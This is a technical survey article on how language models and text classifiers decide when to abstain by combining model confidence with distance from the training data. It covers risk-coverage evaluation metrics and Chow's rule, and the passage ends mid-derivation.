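# Combining distance from the training data with model confidence to decide when a language model should abstain

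## Selective prediction and the two signals

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers some inputs and abstains on the rest, usually leaving those to a person or to a slower and more expensive system. For models that classify or generate text, two signals that take little compute can guide this choice. One is the model's confidence in its output, which comes directly from the probabilities the model computes. The other is the distance between the new text and the model's training texts. Researchers combine the two signals because each fails on different inputs.

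Comment moderation is a typical case. A platform trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a comment is toxic, lets it decide most comments, and passes the doubtful ones to human moderators. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this arrangement in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained a classifier on Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004 to 2015 and applied it to about a million comments from some fifty English-language news sites, of which moderators could review only a fixed share. Sending moderators the comments whose probability $p$ was closest to one half, as measured by $p(1-p)$, worked better than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity probability. A comment at 0.99 is usually toxic, so a moderator's review usually doesn't change the decision. The test assumes that moderators are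 always right, although people also disagree about toxicity.

Researchers now apply the same design to large language models. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) accept a language model's verdict on a post if a score for its correctness reaches a threshold, and otherwise send the post to a reviewer. They choose the threshold that minimises the combined cost of reviews and missed errors.

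A selective predictor therefore has three parts: a model $f$, a score $g$ and a threshold $\tau$. In the notation of Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*,

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)\le\tau\\ \bot & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ stands for abstention and a larger $g$ means more doubt. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate, or average loss, on those inputs. A lower $\tau$ reduces coverage and, if the score is any good, selective risk as well; risk-coverage curves plot this trade-off.

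Only the order of the scores matters here. Any increasing function of $g$, with the threshold moved to match, produces the same abstentions. A score need not be a probability, or even have a meaningful unit, so long as it tends to place wrong answers above right ones. (Units become a problem once there are two scores to combine.)

### Confidence scores

A confidence score uses nothing but the model's output probabilities. For a classifier with classes $c$, the simplest is softmax response (SR), the probability of the predicted class, which some papers call maximum softmax probability. The softmax is the final step that turns the network's raw class scores, the logits, into probabilities. As an uncertainty score it becomes

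$$u_{\mathrm{SR}}(x)=1-\max_c p(c\mid x).$$

Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$u_{\mathrm{ent}}(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

With two classes, softmax response, entropy and $p(1-p)$ rank inputs identically, since the uncertainty each measures grows as $p$ approaches one half. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. The distributions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same softmax response, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04, because the second spreads the remaining probability over two classes.

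Generated text needs something else. A classifier has a fixed list of labels and one distribution over them, whereas a language model computes a new distribution at every step and has practically unlimited possible outputs, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out. The natural starting point is the log-likelihood of the output sequence $y=y_1\dots y_T$ given the input $x$:

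$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

Each token (a word or piece of a word) adds a term that is zero or negative, so long outputs look worse than short ones. Ten tokens at probability 0.9 each give a sequence probability of about 0.35. Fifty such tokens give about 0.005, though the model is no less confident at any step. Dividing by $T$ gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, and perplexity is a rescaling of it:

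$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\Big).$$

Both sequences in the example have a perplexity of 1.11. Low perplexity means high confidence, and ranking by perplexity is the same as ranking by length-normalised likelihood. Neither correction accounts for questions that have many good answers. The model spreads probability across them, so a good answer can have a low likelihood.

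### Density scores

A density score measures how far an input or output lies from the training data in the model's embedding space, where each text is represented by a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. For classifiers, this vector is usually $h(x)$, the output of the penultimate layer, just before the layer that computes the logits. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) use this layer in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*. They also apply spectral normalisation to its weights, which limits how much the layer can stretch its inputs, because earlier work had found that this can help density scores.

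Summarization and translation models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the encoder's final-layer vectors over the input tokens to get an input embedding, and the decoder's final-layer vectors over the output tokens to get an output embedding. They can then measure the distance of each embedding from the training data to check whether the document or its summary is unusual.

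The most common density score is Mahalanobis distance (MD). In its class-conditional form it starts from the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how training embeddings spread around their own class means. The score is the distance to the nearest mean:

$$u_{\mathrm{MD}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance discounts directions in which the training data vary a lot anyway. Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 10 along another, with no correlation between them. A displacement of 10 adds 100 to the score along the first axis and only 1 along the second. (The formula gives a squared distance. Some authors take the root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

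Assuming that all classes share one covariance is a strong assumption, and outliers in the training set can distort the covariance estimate. Robust density estimation (RDE), one of the variants that Vazhentsev and colleagues test, reduces the number of dimensions, then estimates a separate covariance for each class with a method that limits the influence of outliers. Another variant, Mahalanobis++, scales every embedding to length one before computing the distance. According to *MahaVar* (2026), this brings the embeddings closer to the Gaussian shape that the formula assumes.

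Generators have no classes, so Ren and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to the training inputs and another to the reference outputs. They then correct for a weakness of the plain distance, namely that a text can be far from the training mean simply because it is unusual by any standard. Relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, fitted to a broad corpus:

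$$u_{\mathrm{RMD}}(z)=\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma)-\mathrm{MD}(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0).$$

For summarization, the background is C4, a large collection of English web text. For output embeddings, the background Gaussian comes from texts that the model generates from background inputs, so no one has to write reference summaries for web text. The negative log-density of a Gaussian is half the Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so RMD is, up to a constant, twice the logarithm of the ratio of the background density to the in-domain density. A negative RMD suggests that a text resembles the training domain more than it resembles general web text.

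Nearest-neighbour distance does without the Gaussian. If $h_1,\dots,h_k$ are the $k$ training embeddings closest to $h(x)$, then

$$u_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert h(x)-h_i\rVert_2.$$

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction for identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this version. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) includes a variant that uses only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Both can adapt to a training distribution of any shape, but they require storing the training embeddings and searching them for every new input.

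Finally, one can estimate the density itself. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian mixture with one component per class, each with its own covariance, and weights each component by the class's share $\pi_c$ of the training data:

$$q(h(x))=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(h(x);\mu_c,\Sigma_c),\qquad u_{\mathrm{GMM}}(x)=-\log q(h(x)).$$

The minus sign is easy to forget, but without it, familiar inputs would get the highest uncertainty scores because their density is high.

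### Two kinds of error

Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate the need for both signals with "two moons", a standard toy dataset of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. They train a classifier on 2,000 such points and plot uncertainty across the plane. Softmax response and entropy give high uncertainty in the strip between the crescents, where the classes meet. Mahalanobis distance and RDE give high uncertainty in the empty plane around the crescents, but low uncertainty in the strip between them. A hybrid score, which combines a density score and a confidence score into one number, gives high uncertainty in both regions.

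An ambiguous comment can have ordinary vocabulary and an ordinary topic. Thousands of training comments may resemble it, some labelled toxic and some not, so it sits in a dense region near the decision boundary. Its distance to the training data is small regardless of those labels, and a density score therefore misses the error. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) similarly describes uncertainty from conflicting labels as higher in dense regions where classes overlap, and uncertainty from missing knowledge as higher where data are sparse.

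Confidence has the opposite weakness, because it can be high far from the training data. A classifier's last layer is linear, so the gap between two logits keeps growing as an embedding moves away from the boundary in a fixed direction. With two classes, a gap of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Five times as far from the boundary, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, even if no training example was near that point. Generators show something similar. Ren and colleagues trained a summarization model on BBC articles and found that its perplexity was lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on the BBC's own. A common failure on the CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

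Vazhentsev and colleagues also list individual comments with the percentile of each score within the test set. One comment tells its addressee to learn to type and ends with "MORON!". The classifier predicts toxic and the reference label is neutral, though most readers would side with the classifier. This counts as an error, and its uncertainty is at the 93rd percentile by softmax response and the 16th by Mahalanobis distance. A misclassified tweet making a crude joke about Ebola shows the reverse pattern, at the 30th percentile for softmax response and the 74th for Mahalanobis distance. These cases are hand-picked, and being unusual is only weak evidence of being wrong, since the same list includes correct predictions with high scores. For example, "He was really scared", rightly classified as neutral, is at the 62nd percentile for distance and the 1st for softmax response.

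### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The literature usually treats confidence scores as estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and density scores as estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Vazhentsev and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both take this view. In the moderation case, Kivlichan and colleagues give raters' differing views of a comment as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, and new words and misspellings absent from the training data as an example of epistemic uncertainty. More training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

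The formal basis is Bayesian. Instead of one set of network weights $w$, suppose there is a whole distribution of weights that are plausible given the training data $D$. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits in two, as Kang and colleagues set out:

$$H\big(p(y\mid x,D)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H\big(p(y\mid x,w)\big)\big]+I(y;w\mid x,D).$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the weights, and it counts as aleatoric. The second term, the mutual information between the prediction and the weights, measures how much the plausible networks disagree, and it counts as epistemic. An ordinary classifier has only one set of weights $w$, so the second term is zero and all the entropy is counted as aleatoric, whatever its cause.

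The usual reading is therefore an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the true ambiguity of each input is known. Softmax entropy reached its maximum both at a point where the label was almost pure chance and at a point far from the data where the label was fully determined. Unfamiliar inputs can thus get very low or very high confidence, depending on where they fall relative to the decision boundary. Density scores don't measure only unfamiliarity either. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that RDE is hard to beat because its separate class covariances also help it identify decision boundaries.

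Researchers disagree about the categories themselves. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that no classification can define epistemic uncertainty both as the mutual-information term above and as the part that vanishes with more training data. Its counterexample is an uncertainty that no amount of data from the deployment distribution would remove, but that one observation of another kind would. For example, a million more comments might not settle what a slang term means, while asking someone who uses it would. According to the thesis *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), some researchers would replace the dichotomy with a spectrum.

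Despite all this, an abstention rule can still work. It needs two scores that miss different errors, and experiments have to test whether they do. The cause of the doubt matters more for what happens after abstention. Bachar and colleagues send posts with unclear evidence to senior reviewers, while posts that the moderation policy doesn't cover lead to a policy change or further training.

### In-domain, shifted and out-of-scope inputs

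How much a large distance from the training data should count against an answer depends on the kind of input. An in-domain input comes from the distribution the model was trained on, such as another Wikipedia comment for Kivlichan and colleagues' toxicity classifier. A shifted input comes from another distribution but still has a right answer that the model could give. Their news-site comments, for example, differ in topic and slang, and only about 2.5% are toxic, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia, but each comment is still either toxic or not. An out-of-scope input has no right answer among those available. For example, if a classifier that sorts posts into twenty newsgroup topics receives a soup recipe, all twenty of its answers are wrong.

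Abstaining on everything unfamiliar, even when the model is confident, is the correct policy for out-of-scope inputs, but it discards good answers when inputs are only shifted. Ren and colleagues note that their summarization model may well produce usable summaries for publishers it has never seen. They distinguish near shifts, such as news from CNN, from far shifts, such as chat transcripts and Reddit stories, where summary quality is lower.

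Much of the literature calls both shifted and out-of-scope inputs "out-of-distribution" and judges density scores by how well they detect such inputs. Detecting these inputs is a different task from deciding when to abstain, because a score could perfectly separate news-site comments from Wikipedia comments without helping to find the news-site comments that the classifier gets wrong.

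## Scoring an abstention rule with risk-coverage curves

Researchers compare abstention rules by counting the errors each one lets through, usually with a risk-coverage curve. They sort a labelled test set by uncertainty score, drop the most uncertain inputs one by one, and record the error rate on the rest. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, so researchers can compare two scores without first choosing a threshold.

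### A worked example

Suppose a classifier labels six comments. Ordered from most to least confident, the labels are marked 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means the label is wrong. At full coverage, the classifier makes three errors in six, a selective risk of 0.5. If it abstains on the least confident comment, two errors remain among five (0.4). Abstaining on two comments leaves one error in four (0.25), and abstaining on three leaves one in three (0.33). The third abstention raises the risk because it removes a correctly labeled comment. If the classifier labels only the one or two comments it is most confident about, the risk is zero.

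The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these risks. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,\qquad R_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_{(j)},$$

where $e_{(j)}$ is the error on the $j$-th most confident of $N$ inputs. Here it comes to (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.4 + 0.5)/6 = 0.247. A perfect ordering, with all three errors last, gives 0.192. That isn't zero, because at high coverage the classifier has to answer comments that it gets wrong. A random ordering has an expected risk of 0.5 at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.5 too. The score therefore achieves (0.5 − 0.247)/(0.5 − 0.192) = 0.82 of the possible improvement over chance.

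On ambiguous tasks, no score can reliably rank every correct answer above every error. Suppose raters call 60 of 100 near-identical comments toxic and the other 40 neutral. A classifier that labels them all toxic makes 40 errors, and nothing in the texts distinguishes those errors from the 60 correct answers. Rabanser splits the gap between the actual and the perfect curve into five sources of error, including poor ranking and this kind of label noise. He finds that calibration (adjusting confidence values to match actual accuracy) can't fix poor ranking by itself.

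AURC values also depend on how they are computed. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) integrates from a coverage of $1/n$ instead of zero and divides by the width of that range, which gives slightly larger values. It also warns that one curve for five pooled test folds can differ noticeably from the average over the folds. When several inputs have the same score, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the expected risk under a random order of the tied inputs, so the order of the data file has no effect. Ties can easily occur in hybrid scores built from ranks, because all inputs farther from the training data than the most distant reference input get the same rank.

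### What the variants change

Score B, a second score for the same six comments, shows how far the common measures can diverge. Its errors, again from most to least confident, are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. One wrong label now has the highest confidence, but the three correct labels all rank above the other two wrong ones. Whenever the classifier answers three or more comments, it makes the same number of errors with score A as with score B.

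| Measure | Score A | Score B | Perfect | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC, averaged | 0.247 | 0.497 | 0.192 | 0.500 |
| AURC, summed | 1.48 | 2.98 | 1.15 | 3.00 |
| Normalised AURC (1 is perfect) | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean risk at coverages of 50% and above | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUGRC | 0.153 | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.250 |

In their 2023 paper on hybrid scores, Vazhentsev and colleagues add up the risks instead of averaging them. Their values therefore grow with the size of the test set, from 8.55 on a toxicity dataset to 6,299 on Amazon product reviews. Dividing by the number of test inputs should give the average. For softmax response on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated hate speech, 70.97 over about 900 texts is 0.08. On the Amazon reviews, 3,529 over 29,600 texts is 0.12. On SST-5, a set of sentences with five sentiment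 labels, the result is 0.41. That is about the classifier's overall error rate, which would make softmax response no better than chance. The test-set size or the computation probably differs for SST-5.

Summed AURC values can rank scores on one dataset, but their average across datasets would depend almost entirely on the largest one. Percentage reductions also need care, for both sums and averages, because the lowest possible AURC is above zero. Even a perfect ordering would have an AURC only 22% lower than score A's.

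Normalised AURC places a score on a scale between random and perfect ordering, but papers differ on the direction of the scale. In *When should we trust the annotation?* and in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), which studies language models that call external software, 0 is perfect and 1 is random. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite convention. Score A gets 0.18 under the first convention and 0.82 under the second. Normalising hides how often the system is wrong, since a classifier with 1% errors and one with 50% errors can both get 0.82. This does no harm when comparing a hybrid with its own components, because they all rank the errors of one classifier, but it matters more when comparing the hybrid with a deep ensemble, whose averaged predictions also change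 the number of errors.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is common in work on language models. Kang and colleagues define it as the gain in precision from rejecting uncertain outputs, again scaled so that random rejection gets 0 and perfect rejection 1. PRR is negative when a score orders errors worse than chance, although Kang and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. For answers that are simply right or wrong, AURC is one minus the area under the accuracy curve, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes, so a PRR computed from that curve is the normalised AURC with 1 as the best value. Some papers use a different curve or range of rejection rates, and PRR values from two papers are comparable only if both match. In the function-calling study, one likelihood score beats another on all ten data splits by PRR, but on only seven by normalised AURC.

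Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues also report the area over the first 50% of rejections, because they argue that a system can rarely reject more than half its cases in practice. This measure ignores the order within the more confident half, so scores A and B tie on it. That suits a platform that must decide most comments automatically, but not a clinic that would let a model handle only the tenth of cases it is most confident about. The choice of measure can also change which method scores best. In predicting deaths from hospital notes, Monte Carlo dropout led over the first half of the curve, with 0.49 against 0.47 for the best hybrid, but the hybrids led over the whole curve.

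Errors in generated text are often a matter of degree. Selective risk can account for this because its definition accepts any loss, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out. Ren and colleagues plot the average quality of the remaining outputs against the abstention rate, measuring quality by, for example, a summary's word overlap with a reference summary. With a good abstention score, this curve rises as more outputs are rejected. Any fault in the quality measure also affects the curve. Word overlap, for instance, gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. The choice of measure can also reverse the trend. When Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues let a model abstain on individual diagnosis codes instead of whole patient records, accuracy improved strongly. F1, which balances missed codes against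 wrongly assigned ones, improved over the first 10% of rejections but then dropped sharply, because the rule was discarding too many correct codes.

### Confident errors

Score B's AURC is almost that of a random ordering, although only one comment is out of place, because AURC gives confident errors a large weight. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) rewrites AURC as an average loss in which the weight depends on the confidence rank. An error has weight $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the share of inputs with at least that error's confidence. The weight is 4.6 for an error at the edge of the most confident 1% of inputs and 0.69 for an error at the median confidence.

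Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weighting is a defect. Selective risk divides the errors by the number of answered inputs, so a single error among the first few answers makes the risk enormous. They divide by the number of all inputs instead. The resulting generalised risk is the share of inputs that the model both answers and gets wrong, and AUGRC is the area under its curve. An error now has weight $1-q$, or 0.99 and 0.5 at the same two positions. For right-or-wrong answers,

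$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by each measure on six image datasets, and the top three differed between measures on five of them. In one case, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled, raised its AURC. Toxicity datasets contain many doubtful labels, so AURC may well be unreliable there too, although the experiments cover only images.

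The extra weight on confident errors comes from averaging over all coverages equally, including a coverage of 1% that hardly anyone would use. It isn't based on any estimate of harm, even if confident errors are the most dangerous.

When two scores rank the answers of the same classifier, $a$ is fixed and AUGRC orders the scores exactly as $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) therefore does not count AUGRC as an independent check. This limitation applies when comparing a hybrid with its components, but usually not when comparing a hybrid with an ensemble.

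These measures treat minor and serious errors alike unless the loss distinguishes them. Otherwise, in content moderation, publishing a threat and deleting a joke each count as one error. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC even if one makes far more serious errors, and that AURC and a measure that weights errors by severity can rank two systems in opposite orders.

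### Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different target

AUROC measures how well a score separates positive cases from negative ones, but papers on abstention define the positives differently. In failure detection, the positives are wrong answers, as in the table. In out-of-distribution detection, they are inputs from another source, whether or not the model answers them correctly.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 in-domain comments wrong and 150 of 1,000 comments from another site wrong. A distance score ranks every comment from the other site above every in-domain comment but orders the comments within each site at random. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting the other site but only 0.56 for detecting errors, where chance is 0.5. Abstaining on the whole second site halves coverage and lowers the error rate only from 12.5% to 10%. If the second thousand were instead out-of-scope inputs, so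 that every answer to them was wrong, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting errors.

On the Amazon reviews, a density score does poorly at selective prediction. With the ELECTRA language model as classifier, robust density estimation has a summed AURC of 5,759 in the 2023 study, compared with 3,529 for softmax response. The classifier's error rate on validation data was about 26%, which would give a summed AURC near 7,800 for random ordering and near 1,100 for perfect ordering. On the scale where 1 is perfect, the density score gets roughly 0.31 and softmax response 0.64. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that most errors on such datasets come from ambiguity rather than unfamiliar texts.

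### A fair test of a hybrid score

A hybrid score can look better than its components simply because it has adjustable weights. The grid search in the 2023 study covers 11 weights and 15 pairs of thresholds, 165 settings in all, some of which practically reduce the hybrid to one of its components. If researchers picked the best setting on the test set, the hybrid could hardly do worse than its components. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead use a fifth of the training set as validation data and choose the settings separately for each trained model. Ideally, neither the classifier nor the density estimate is fitted to the validation texts, since familiarity and confidence are both artificially high on training data.

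Results should include both base scores, because the stronger one varies by dataset. With ELECTRA, Mahalanobis distance has a summed AURC of 11.8 on ParaDetox, a toxicity dataset, compared with 27.2 for softmax response (lower is better). On the Amazon reviews, softmax response is better, at 3,529 compared with 4,693. A hybrid that beats only the weaker score is no improvement, since a user could switch to the stronger one.

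Differences between training runs can be larger than the gain from combining scores. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues trained five models to detect depression from the social-media posts of 224 people. The best hybrid got a normalised score of 0.24 ± 0.20, its density component 0.17 ± 0.18 and softmax response 0.01 ± 0.19. These figures don't show that the hybrid is better than the density score alone. Since all three scores use the same five models, the differences within each run would be more informative than the overlapping spreads. Repeating the training also doesn't measure how much the results depend on which examples are in the test set. Traub and colleagues address this by resampling each test set 500 times and running paired significance tests, corrected for the number of comparisons.

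Comparing only the areas under two curves can also hide the fact that they cross. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a policy that is better at 50–70% coverage but worse at 80% can still have the better area. A comparison should therefore give the abstention rate at which the hybrid overtakes its components or falls behind them. It should also give the risk at a few realistic coverages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, does this for 80% and 90%. For models trained to abstain, which may offer only one operating point, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares risk at the trained model's coverage.

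Finally, a fair test includes a percentage breakdown of its inputs into in-domain, shifted and out-of-scope, because changing the second thousand comments in the example above from shifted to out-of-scope turned a nearly useless score into an excellent one.

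## What the best abstention rule looks like in theory

The best abstention rule also depends on the mix of inputs. A density score can't improve the rule when all inputs are in-domain and the model's probabilities are exact, but a density score is necessary when some inputs are out-of-scope. For shifted inputs, it can help only where the model's confidence is wrong.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $d$. Write $m(x)=\max_c p(c\mid x)$ for the probability of the predicted class. If the probabilities are exact, answering $x$ costs $1-m(x)$ on average, so the cheapest policy is to

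$$\text{abstain if}\quad 1-m(x)>d.$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. Chow, who wrote about the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If a moderator's review costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, the classifier should decide every comment for which $m(x)$ is at least 0.9 and send the rest to a moderator. A platform with a fixed number of moderators can use the same rule and adjust $d$ until the moderators can handle the number of abstentions.

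The density of the input, $p(x)$, has no effect on the choice. The total expected cost is

$$\int p(x)\,\Big[(1-m(x))\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{answer }x\}+d\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{abstain on }x\}\Big]\,dx,$$

and $p(x)$ multiplies both options equally. A rare comment adds less to the total than a common one, but the cheaper option is the same for both. If the exact probability for a very unusual comment is 0.95, the classifier has a 5% chance of being wrong about it, and its unusualness adds no information about that chance.

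*Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule for a wider class of losses. The model abstains when the expected loss exceeds the penalty for abstaining. With log loss, the expected loss is the entropy of the class probabilities.

They also derive Chow's rule in another way. For a fixed classifier, they look for an "idealized" input distribution $Q$ on which the classifier has a low expected loss, with a penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, for moving away from the real input distribution $P$. The system then abstains on inputs where the ratio $Q/P$ is low. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the ratio is

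$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{L(x)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $L(x)$ is the expected loss at $x$ and $Z$ is a constant. The ratio falls as the expected loss rises, so thresholding one is the same as thresholding the other. For right-or-wrong answers and exact probabilities, that is Chow's rule again. Despite its name, this density ratio doesn't measure distance from the training data, since an unusual text with a low expected loss gets a high ratio.

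### Adding out-of-scope inputs

Chow's rule assumes that every input has a right answer among the classes. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, drop this assumption. Let $P_{\text{in}}$ be the distribution of in-domain inputs and $P_{\text{out}}$ that of out-of-scope inputs. They minimise

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{answered, wrong})+c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(\text{abstained})+c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(\text{answered}).$$

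Here $c_{\text{in}}$ is the penalty for abstaining on an in-domain input, and $c_{\text{out}}$ is the penalty for answering an out-of-scope input. The remaining weight, $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$, is the penalty for answering an in-domain input wrongly. Abstaining on an out-of-scope input carries no penalty. Each probability is calculated within its own group, in-domain or out-of-scope, so the penalties must also reflect how common out-of-scope inputs are.

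As before, the best choice can be found separately for each $x$. Answering adds $(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(x)(1-m(x))+c_{\text{out}}P_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the total, and abstaining adds $c_{\text{in}}P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the optimal rule, which is to abstain if

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,(1-m(x))+c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}>c_{\text{in}}.$$

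Density no longer cancels, because $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ appears only in the cost of answering. The first term is the confidence term, and the second contains the density ratio, which is high for texts more typical of out-of-scope inputs than of in-domain ones. Where $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is zero, the system always abstains.

With $c_{\text{out}}=0$, the density term disappears, leaving Chow's rule with a threshold of $c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. With $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$, in-domain errors carry no penalty, and the rule depends only on the density ratio. This is the best rule for detecting out-of-scope inputs. Between these extremes, the rule uses both confidence and the density ratio.

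If $c_{\text{in}}=0.2$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, the remaining 0.5 is the penalty for an in-domain error. The system then abstains on every input that scores above 0.2.

| Top probability | Density ratio | Confidence term | Density term | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | answer |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 | abstain |
| 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.31 | abstain |
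| 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 | abstain |

The confidence term alone is enough to reject the input with a top probability of 0.50, and the density term alone is enough to reject the one with a density ratio of 1. The last input is rejected because its two terms add up to more than 0.2, though neither exceeds 0.2 by itself. A system that checked each term separately against that limit would answer it.

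The rule also sets a confidence threshold that rises with the density ratio. With these penalties, the system answers only if the top probability $m(x)$ is at least $0.6+0.6\,P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$. The threshold is 0.6 when the ratio is zero and 0.78 when it is 0.3. Above a ratio of two thirds, the threshold exceeds 1, so the system always abstains.

### How confidence alone can fail

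A classifier's probabilities are conditional on the input belonging to one of its classes. Suppose it knows nine newsgroup topics, and some posts are about a tenth that was absent from its training data. If $P(y\mid x)$ is the true probability of topic $y$ among all ten, then for each known topic even a perfect classifier computes

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(10\mid x)}.$$

One post is about the tenth topic with probability 0.9 and about the most likely known topic with probability 0.08. The classifier assigns probability only to known topics, so its top probability is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. A second post is certainly about a known topic, and the most likely one has probability 0.7, which is also the classifier's top probability. Softmax response ranks the first post as safer, although the classifier's answer to it has an 8% chance of being right, compared with 70% for the second.

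Narasimhan and colleagues construct a more extreme case, in which all the known topics are equally likely for every post. With nine topics, the top probability is always 1/9. If the system answers whenever the top probability is at least some value of 1/9 or less, it answers every post, even if 99% of them are about the tenth topic. If it demands anything higher, it abstains on every post, even if 99% are about known topics. The optimal rule does the opposite in both cases, as long as its own limit on the probability of the tenth topic lies between 1% and 99%. (The published proof has "accept" and "reject" the wrong way round. The cases here follow the paper's definitions.)

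The case in which Chow's rule abstains on everything is a weaker objection to the rule than the case in which it answers everything. The proof sets $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$, so misclassifying an in-domain post carries no penalty. But a classifier that assigns equal probability to nine topics is wrong about eight posts in nine, and most operators would want it to abstain. Answering everything, in the other case, is a failure under any sensible penalties.

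### The same rule from other objectives

The additive form doesn't depend on this particular set of costs. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, require the system to answer at least a share $t$ of in-domain inputs. Subject to that, they minimise a weighted sum of the selective risk on in-domain inputs (weight $1-\alpha$) and the share of out-of-scope inputs that the system answers (weight $\alpha$). The optimal score is

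$$s(x)=r(x)+\frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

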